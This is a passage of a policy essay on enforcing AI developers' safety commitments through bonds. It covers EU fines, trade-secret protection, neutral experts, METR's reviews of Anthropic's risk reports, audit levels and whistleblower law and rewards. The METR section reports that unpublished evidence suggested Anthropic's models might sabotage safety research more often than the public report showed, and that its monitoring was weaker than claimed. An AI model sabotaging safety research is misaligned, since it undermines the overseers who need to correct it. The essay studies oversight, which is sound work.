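The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, although secondary accounts of the fine differ. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and the €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose the fine for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

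A large developer could therefore lose far more in Europe for hiding evidence than the $1 million per violation it could lose in California for breaking its framework. It makes sense for the penalty for hiding evidence to be larger, because a guilty developer would refuse to disclose if refusing were cheaper than being found in breach.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures sooner, such as keeping the model off the market, based on an initial finding of infringement. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of 10 years, so a developer that deletes its test records after one year may not have them when it needs to defend itself.

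The Commission uses these powers to enforce the AI Act, so a broken promise in a safety framework matters only if it bears on the provider's duties under the Act. However, the Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

A claimant seeking forfeiture of a bond also can't use the Commission's file. The regulation generally bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains in its proceedings. The accused provider can get access to the file, but only for those proceedings or related cases under the Act. But a developer remains free to share its own documents, so the bond could require it to give the adjudicator a copy of anything it sends the Commission about the promise in dispute.

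### Limiting who can read a trade secret

A test log can reveal how a developer prompts its models, what tools it gives them and where the models fail. Competitors would like to know all of this. But the harm from disclosure depends on who reads the log, so secrecy is usually a better reason to limit who can read it than to withhold it.

In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, but a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The argument would be even weaker against an adjudicator's order, because an adjudicator can limit access to a log to a few people who have signed confidentiality agreements, whereas the summaries AB 2013 requires are available to every competitor.

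American courts do this through *protective orders*, which specify who may read sensitive documents and what they may do with them. The strictest orders allow only the claimant's outside lawyers and experts to see the material. Excluding the claimant's own staff matters most when the claimant is a competitor.

The EU regulation has a similar arrangement for an accused provider that wants to see the Commission's full file, which may contain other companies' secrets. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted documents. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years afterward. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh its importance to the provider's defense. A bond could apply the same rules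 to a claimant's advisers.

For more sensitive material, the adjudicator can use a reading room, where people examine documents on a secure computer and can't take copies away. The Commission can require people to view documents only on its own premises.

Whoever runs the reading room has some control over the work done there. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched the company's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines, but said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. Even an accident like this can destroy a week of work by a claimant's experts. A bond's reading room should belong to the adjudicator or a neutral company, with its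 own backups.

Developers also have an incentive to label too much as secret. The EU regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify its claim of confidentiality for each document or passage, provide a redacted copy, and briefly describe each thing it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This puts the burden of showing secrecy on the company, which knows why the information might be secret.

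A neutral reviewer can check redactions without reading them all. Suppose a developer has blacked out 200 passages, and 20 of them contain nothing secret but would embarrass the company. A reviewer who reads 20 passages chosen at random has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the improper redactions. If any turn up, the reviewer could check the other 180 passages at the developer's expense. This should discourage careless redaction. A random sample would often miss a single crucial passage, though, so the claimant should also be able to pick some passages for review.

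### Dangerous findings

Some records are too dangerous to show even to outside lawyers, for example a hacking log with working attacks or a biology test with instructions that would help someone make a weapon. The best solution is to have a neutral expert read the record and answer a specific question for the adjudicator, such as "Did the model finish all 400 tasks before June 1?"

The expert has to be independent and able to keep secrets. When the European Commission appoints one, it checks for shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and for contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It also assesses the expert's security arrangements. The provider can object to the choice, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

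METR is one example of how an expert can handle such information. It sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). For the most sensitive work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename when they discuss it.

Under this remedy, the claimant could lose the case because of an answer it can't check. The expert might have counted a crashed task as finished, or answered a question that missed the point. The claimant should be able to suggest questions, see how the expert reached the answer as far as safety allows, and have its own security-cleared expert repeat the work. The adjudicator should also be free to read the record, since it has to decide how much weight the answer deserves.

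### Legal privilege and users' privacy

Developers may also withhold communications with their lawyers. Legal privilege protects these so that clients can ask for honest advice, including on whether a skipped test would break a promise. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). If an engineer writes to a lawyer that 90 tasks didn't run, the message may be privileged, but the claimant can still ask the engineer how many tasks ran.

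Companies sometimes route ordinary investigations through their lawyers to keep them private. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who had sued, because it concluded that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuits. Mandiant had a contract for similar work before the breach, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators.

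A bond can prevent most disputes over legal privilege by classifying the test logs, safeguard settings and approvals it lists as business records, which the developer must produce even if it also sent them to a lawyer. For any other message it withholds, the developer should list the date, sender, recipient and general subject. If the claimant disputes an entry, someone other than the adjudicator should read the message, because an adjudicator who has read a confession in a privileged memo can't easily forget it. Asking developers to waive privilege altogether would be a mistake, because some would then stop asking their lawyers whether a planned action would break a commitment.

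Users' conversations raise a different problem, because the people whose privacy is at stake are not parties to the dispute. Most disputes about a skipped test don't involve these conversations, but an adjudicator might need them if the developer promised that a filter would block certain requests and the claimant alleges that the filter often failed.

Courts can order large disclosures. In January 2026, a federal judge in the *New York Times* case upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names helps, but people also describe their illnesses, families and workplaces in the conversations.

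An adjudicator checking a filter would need only a sample of the requests the filter should have blocked. If the filter misses 5 percent of them, a random sample of 2,000 would usually be enough to measure the failure rate to within about one percentage point. A neutral expert could read the sample in a secure room, report the rate and delete the copies. The expert would have to choose the sample, because a developer that chose it could leave out the failures.

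### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR read evidence that the public couldn't see and then published its conclusions, much as a neutral expert would in a dispute over a bond. However, the reviews did not decide whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

From the beginning, METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it removed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other evidence in writing and in conversation. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR could read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

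A review of a company's written case can also find mistakes in its reasoning. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR (2026) had also relied on outside evidence, to a lesser degree, in the March review. It would have been less confident then if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An adjudicator's expert should likewise be able to examine evidence beyond the records the developer chooses to cite.

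*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the clearest case of hidden evidence changing an evaluator's mind. It relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the internal version added examples of worrying behavior by Anthropic's models and of how the company's monitoring had responded.

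After reading the unpublished material, METR thought the public evidence understated how likely models were to sabotage safety research in two of the ways METR considered, and overstated how strong the monitoring was. It still agreed that the overall risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR also assessed the redactions and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

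An expert's short answer can conceal a close call, as another part of the August report shows. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

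METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a developer's bond depended on a threshold of two, an expert who reported only "below the limit" would hide the most important fact in the case. The expert should also report the measurement, how uncertain it is, and whether a reasonable change in method would reverse the answer.

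### What depended on Anthropic's consent

METR had no right to this evidence except by agreement with Anthropic. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing. While Anthropic reviewed the text, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and improved one part of the methodology, but they did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic used its rights much more heavily in the next assessment, which METR published on November 5. METR staff had worked at the company for more than 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right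 to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

The reason for the redactions is plausible. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding the company's research back, which a competitor could use. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to take METR's word for much of it. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

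In a dispute over a bond, the decision could be fair even if the public never saw the secret evidence, as long as the adjudicator and the claimant's approved experts had read it. A developer should be able to keep secrets out of the published ruling, but not withhold them from the adjudicator.

Needing Anthropic's consent also limited what METR could investigate. Brinsa writes that the company could decline individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It may have had a good reason. But if a developer had promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety, this is the check that would test the promise, and the developer could have cancelled it before it was finished.

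Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had similar freedom in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each could withdraw partway or redact non-public information. METR relied on good relations with the companies, and this shaped the process. METR later acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. That risk puts anyone who has to judge redactions in an awkward position.

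Anthropic has since given up some of this control. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers.

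| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its analysis without approval, although Anthropic can remove certain categories of information |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment team sees | The same as in tier 2 |

Even in the top tier, Anthropic normally withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it rarely matters to an assessment of risk. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's analysis, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category it may remove. METR can publish its view of whether a removal was justified and describe the access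 it received.

Some critics think no arrangement of this kind can work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

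METR publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and redactions, so the results don't suggest that it has been timid. The objection about authority is stronger, because a company that tolerates criticism this year may not next year. A bond can fix that by making the inspection rights irrevocable and letting the adjudicator rule on disputed redactions. But it can't create independent experts where few exist, so the adjudicator may have to choose between a specialist with friends at the company and an outsider who understands the tests less well.

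### Four levels of assurance

How much access an expert needs also depends on how far the adjudicator trusts the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. As the levels rise, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's word.

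Applied to the promise to finish the 400-task test, the four levels might require access like this.

| Level | Access to check the 400-task test |
|---|---|
| 1 | The log and an explanation from the developer |
| 2 | Internal records that the auditor chooses, interviews with staff, and files on earlier tests |
| 3 | The saved model, plus evidence the developer doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's usage records |
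| 4 | Continuous access to the testing systems, with records that go to a third party as the test runs |

At the first level, an auditor could find that 90 tasks were missing from an honest log but would probably not detect a forged log. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. At the second level, a forger would also have to prepare the staff and make the log consistent with older files. At the third level, the cloud provider's records might show that the computers were idle the night the missing tasks supposedly ran.

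The fourth level would make forgery harder still, because the record would leave the developer's control before anyone knew there would be a dispute. It would be expensive and intrusive, and the auditor's access would become a target for thieves. METR's new position inside Anthropic has some features of this level, since the team can watch training and safeguards in operation, but Anthropic still controls the terms.

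A bond can use different levels for different promises. Random checks could use the second level, which would be cheap enough to repeat several times a year. Once a claimant has met a trigger and $100 million is at stake, the developer has a much stronger reason to forge a record, so the adjudicator should be able to demand the third. The fourth makes sense mainly for promises that no one can check afterward, such as keeping a monitor on whenever a dangerous model is running inside the company.

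## What can whistleblowers prove, and how are they protected?

An auditor with broad access still has to know where to look. An engineer who saw a test stop at task 310 can tell the auditor which run to open, and may know that a manager approved the release anyway. Insiders who report wrongdoing to someone able to act on it are *whistleblowers*. An adjudicator can use what they provide as a reason to demand records, as documentary proof, or as testimony about what managers knew. Each use requires a different degree of trust in the whistleblower.

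### Tips

A tip needs the least support, because the adjudicator can check it without believing it. Suppose an anonymous message claims that the 400-task test was unfinished at release, and only one such message in ten is right. The message alone would not prove the claim, but checking it is worthwhile when the bond is $100 million, because a developer that finished the test can produce a completion record for about $10,000.

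The most useful tips are specific enough to tell the adjudicator what records to request. If a whistleblower reports that "run 7 stopped at 2 a.m. on May 31 because a server failed," the adjudicator can request the log that will confirm or contradict the claim, which isn't possible with a general complaint like "the safety team cuts corners." Anonymity does little harm at this stage because the proof will come from the log. It does make follow-up questions harder, unless the reporting system lets the adjudicator reply to the whistleblower without learning who they are.

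A tip alone would not meet any of the triggers in the model clause, but if the tip is specific, the adjudicator could use it to choose which promise to examine in its next check.

### Documents

A document can prove a breach even if the insider never testifies, but the adjudicator has to know that it is genuine. The adjudicator can compare the file's hash with one the developer submitted earlier, look for the same file on a colleague's computer, or order the developer to produce the original. In the Moscow laboratory case, the arbitrators relied on a whistleblower's copy of the database only after fragments from the laboratory's disks had matched it.

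Genuine documents can still mislead because the insider chose them and may have seen only part of the project. The contractor's screenshot, for example, doesn't show what happened overnight.

US courts also restrict *hearsay*, a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers as proof that the statement is true, because nobody can question the person who made it. In federal court, a claimant can still use an employee's message against the company if the employee wrote it while working there and it concerned their job. California generally also requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company, so a junior engineer's message might be admissible in federal court but not in a California court. Both systems have an exception for routine business records, which should cover most test logs. Arbitrators don't normally apply hearsay rules, but they can give second-hand statements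 less weight.

Taking a document may also breach the insider's duty of confidentiality. Article 9(3) of the International Bar Association's 2020 rules lets a tribunal decide when to exclude illegally obtained evidence. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), the tribunal refused to consider papers that Methanex had obtained through trespass and a search of an office building's rubbish. In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, the tribunal in 2015 admitted hacked government documents that were already online, except for legally privileged ones. An engineer who copies a log that their job allows them to read has behaved much better than a trespasser, and may have broken a contract without breaking the law. The tribunal can often avoid deciding whether to admit the copy by treating it as a tip and ordering the developer to produce the original.

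The insider may still face a lawsuit. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A promise made only in a bond is not a law, so an insider who gives a log to the bond's adjudicator might not be protected. The bond should therefore include the developer's written permission for such disclosures. Insiders can also reduce the risk by reporting a run's number and date instead of copying its log, so that they don't store functional attacks on their personal laptops.

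### Testimony about what managers knew

Logs can show that a test stopped early, but they rarely show whether executives knew. This matters if a bond imposes an extra forfeiture for deliberate concealment, which would have to be proved by clear and convincing evidence under the terms suggested earlier.

An engineer who says "I told the head of safety on May 30 that 90 tasks hadn't run" gives first-hand evidence of what one manager knew, which a claim that "everyone knew" does not. The adjudicator can look for support in a calendar entry, a message the engineer sent after the meeting, or a colleague's matching account from a separate interview. Records from before the dispute are especially valuable because resentment at being fired, or a current employee's fear of the company, may affect what a witness says.

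Anonymity is a bigger problem for testimony than for tips, because a developer can't easily challenge the motives or knowledge of someone it can't identify. Under the International Bar Association's rules, a tribunal normally disregards a written statement if the witness misses the hearing without a valid reason. But the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted protected witnesses in a match-fixing case against the Macedonian football club Pobeda, which it decided in 2010. The safeguards for such witnesses include letting the tribunal check who they are and the other side's lawyers question them. An adjudicator could use the same arrangement for an AI engineer, but a finding of deliberate concealment should not depend on an anonymous witness alone.

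### How often do insiders expose wrongdoing?

The best-known evidence about whistleblowers comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent of detections, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial markets regulator. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

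Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also couldn't include frauds that nobody discovered.

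Later studies suggest that rewards work. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, those shares should have fallen.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the whistleblower rewards that the SEC began to offer under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. They compared companies already exposed to similar claims under state whistleblower laws with companies for which the threat was new. They estimated that the program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent in the newly exposed companies.

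Whether these results carry over to AI depends partly on how many people know about a breach. OpenAI publicly credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Many more people may work in data centers or for suppliers.

If each of *n* people who know about a breach has an independent probability *q* of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is:

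1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 85 people know about a violation and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 82 percent. If only five know, it is about 10 percent. A developer that trains a forbidden model may have to involve dozens of people, but one that skips the end of a test may involve only a few. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these groups further. They suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though someone at the company could remove that training.

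### Who does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not be violating any law. SB 53 closes much of this gap in California by making it illegal for a large developer to break its safety framework.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the Act works alongside California's general whistleblower law. Together, the two laws protect any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer broke its framework and reports this to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. The employee is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

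The protection is much narrower for dangers that don't involve a violation. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many staff that includes. The danger must also involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who expects a cyberattack to cause $200 million in damage might not be protected.

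According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final amendment narrowed this to employees responsible for those incidents. Criticism of this change is fair for general warnings about danger, but it applies less to reports that a developer broke its framework, because the general law protects other employees who make them. The most serious omission is contractors, who often test models. Neither law clearly covers them, although LawAI thinks that some who work full-time for one company could argue that they are employees.

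SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief its board every quarter. LawAI notes that a company could still guess who made a report if only a few people are eligible to use the channel, and that the Act does not explicitly forbid it from trying to identify them. The Act also does not guarantee anonymity to someone who reports to the Attorney General, though the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests.

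The European Union's AI Act extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act from August 2, 2026. The directive already protected reports about some related matters, such as product safety. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers as well as employees, and protects colleagues and relatives from retaliation over the report. It also protects someone who goes to the press if the public faces an imminent danger, whereas SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure. But an employee who reports that a developer broke its safety framework has to connect the breach to the developer's duties under EU law.

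The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, along with double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into arbitration.

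The bill would protect some people whom SB 53 leaves out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion and warned a government body. Existing law might not have protected that employee, but the bill would have if the employee reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI wasn't dealing with it properly.

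The bill would be less helpful to someone who only knows that a developer broke its framework, because state law imposes the duty to follow one. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warned in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out employees who report violations of state AI law, as well as evaluators under contract to test models. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, so an evaluator paid by a testing company may have no claim against the developer that hired the company.

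Congress has not passed the bill. It is still in the Senate committee that received it the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, Congress was still deciding what to include in it. If Congress does not enact the protections before its term ends in January, either as a separate bill or as part of the defense bill, the sponsors will have to start again.

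None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a complaint only to a private adjudicator. A bond should therefore include its own promise not to retaliate. The promise should cover contractors and evaluators, and the people it protects should be able to enforce it themselves.

### Who has to prove retaliation?

Insiders who claim retaliation face the same difficulty as claimants in a dispute over a skipped test, because the company has most of the evidence of why it fired them. The table shows how different laws divide the burden of proof.

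| Law | What the insider has to show | What the employer then has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | More likely than not, a protected report contributed to the punishment | By clear and convincing evidence, it would have done the same for legitimate reasons |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | The same | The same |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | The insider made a protected report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal | It had properly justified grounds |

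The American rules can help an employee win a close case. Suppose a court finds a 60 percent chance that an engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 70 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. She would win, because 70 percent is probably not clear and convincing evidence. The proposed federal Act uses the burdens of proof from an aviation law, which also apply to whistleblower claims at public companies. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers at public companies do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

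The EU rule is easier still for the employee, because the court presumes that the report contributed to the dismissal and the employer has to rebut that.

Under any of these laws, though, the employer has to justify its actions only if the report was protected. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing would help her link the dismissal to her concerns, but she would first need a law that covered what she had reported.

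The same issue could arise in a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in June over his dismissal the previous September. He alleges that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rejected safety mechanisms and fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

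SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI fired Kim, so he can't rely on its protection for warnings about catastrophic danger. He argues in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, perhaps so that his warnings about danger will count as reports of violations under the general whistleblower law. If the court accepts this argument, the timing of his dismissal would be useful evidence under that law. His claim for wrongful discharge is harder to prove, because California courts require the protected conduct to have been a substantial reason for the dismissal.

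Kim's account could also be evidence of how xAI handled safety, but he has a financial interest in the case and now leads an AI safety organization. An adjudicator would want messages between Kim and Ba, the presentation slides, and any record of when Ba decided to fire him.

Lawyers disagree about how much a successful employee could recover under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, court orders against the employer and legal fees. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and expects further litigation over which remedies are available. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. LawAI considers this far too small to deter a large developer, but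 an employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also discourage reports without firing anyone. In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

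That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

An agreement like this can keep a breach hidden even if no court would enforce it, because few people will risk $2 million to test it. It also makes silence from former employees weak evidence that a developer kept its promises. A bond could require the developer to give the adjudicator its standard employment, contractor and exit agreements. If any of them penalized people for talking to the adjudicator, the developer would owe a fixed sum, even if no one had signed that agreement.

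### Alabama's request for names

Investigators can expose insiders too. In its August subpoena, Alabama asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had raised a safety concern about its model tests. The Next Web noted that the request had no date limit and wasn't confined to the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

The request makes sense for an investigator, because someone who warned OpenAI about an unsealed test environment could testify that managers knew of the danger. But to comply, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, possibly including people who had complained in confidence or about something unrelated.

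Earlier that month, Alabama and 14 other states had asked OpenAI to ensure that no one suffered "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing. According to The Next Web, the two documents worked together. This is partly right, because a company that had given the state an employee's name would struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the employee's complaint. But the states' demand covers only *protected* whistleblowing, and many people on the list may have raised concerns that no law protects. The demand also can't stop a manager from quietly passing someone over for promotion.

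Alabama could have better protected the people who complained by first asking for the complaints with a code in place of each name. Investigators could then have chosen the relevant complaints and had outside lawyers contact the people who wrote them. An adjudicator should use the same method and tell the developer which managers may see the names.

### Confidential staff interviews

Scheduled interviews can help insiders speak without exposing themselves. If the adjudicator's expert interviews 40 people every six months, attending an interview doesn't mark anyone as a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person contact between staff and outside verifiers, and suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has claimed. An engineer may be one of the few people who know that a claim such as "we completed all 400 tasks on May 29" is false.

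The interviewer could choose some people at random and always include those who run the promised tests. The interviewer should ask everyone the same narrow questions, such as whether they know of a promised test that the team didn't finish. Narrow questions protect the developer's secrets. Managers and company lawyers should not be in the room.

Suppose five people know about a skipped test, and interviews raise each person's chance of reporting it from 2 to 10 percent. The chance that at least one of them reports it rises from about 10 to 41 percent. In the earlier example, four random checks a year had a 20 percent chance of finding a skipped test. If every report led to a successful check, the two methods together would have about a 53 percent chance of finding it. The expected loss on a $100 million bond would be about $53 million, enough to deter a developer that could make $25 million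 by releasing early.

The adjudicator can hide the whistleblower's identity by including the suspicious test in its next ordinary checks, though the developer might still guess who talked if only two people knew. Interviews also work poorly against a small group of loyal employees who agree on a story, since they can prepare for predictable questions. Interviews that reveal no violation are therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than a complete log.

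### Paying insiders from a forfeited bond

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar share of a $100 million forfeiture would be $10 million to $30 million.

A reward may have to be large to offset an insider's risk. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in equity, a 50 percent chance of losing it if she reports a breach, and a 25 percent chance that her report will lead to a forfeiture and earn her the reward. Her expected loss is $1 million, so the reward has to exceed $4 million before reporting makes financial sense. Better protection from retaliation would allow a smaller reward.

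Large rewards also attract bad reports. With a $10 million reward, even someone with a 1 percent chance of being right could expect $100,000 on average. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. The terms of a bond can limit this by restricting payment to specific information that leads to proof in the developer's records. Someone who falsely reports that a test was left unfinished would then earn nothing if the log shows that it finished. The terms can also ban people who repeatedly file baseless reports.

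Delay is harder to prevent because the insider may earn more by waiting. Suppose a developer forfeits $100,000 for each day that a promised monitor is off, and the insider gets 20 percent. Reporting on day 10 would earn $200,000, and reporting on day 100 would earn $2 million. The reward should instead start at a fixed sum and fall each week after the insider learns of the breach. The SEC can reduce a whistleblower's award for unreasonable delay, but a schedule known in advance would be clearer.

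An insider could also profit by letting a breach happen. An engineer who notices on May 30 that a test won't finish by the June 1 release could warn the company and earn nothing, or stay quiet and collect millions after the release. The developer should provide a separate fund that pays a smaller reward for a documented warning that prevents a breach. The bond should pay nothing to anyone who deliberately caused the breach.

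Rewards can also make a witness less believable, because the developer's lawyers will point out that she gets $10 million only if the adjudicator finds a breach. The bond should pay her for the information that led to the records, whether or not she testifies. If the log shows 310 completed tasks, the adjudicator doesn't need to decide whether the reward influenced her.

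## Should a developer that reports its own breach forfeit less?

When an insider reports an unfinished test to the adjudicator, managers at the company often already know about it. They could report it themselves, but they have little reason to if the developer would lose its whole bond either way. The bond's terms can give them a reason by offering *leniency*, a smaller forfeiture for a developer that reports its own breach and cooperates. But if the forfeiture is reduced too much, breaking a commitment can become cheaper.

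### How large should the discount be?

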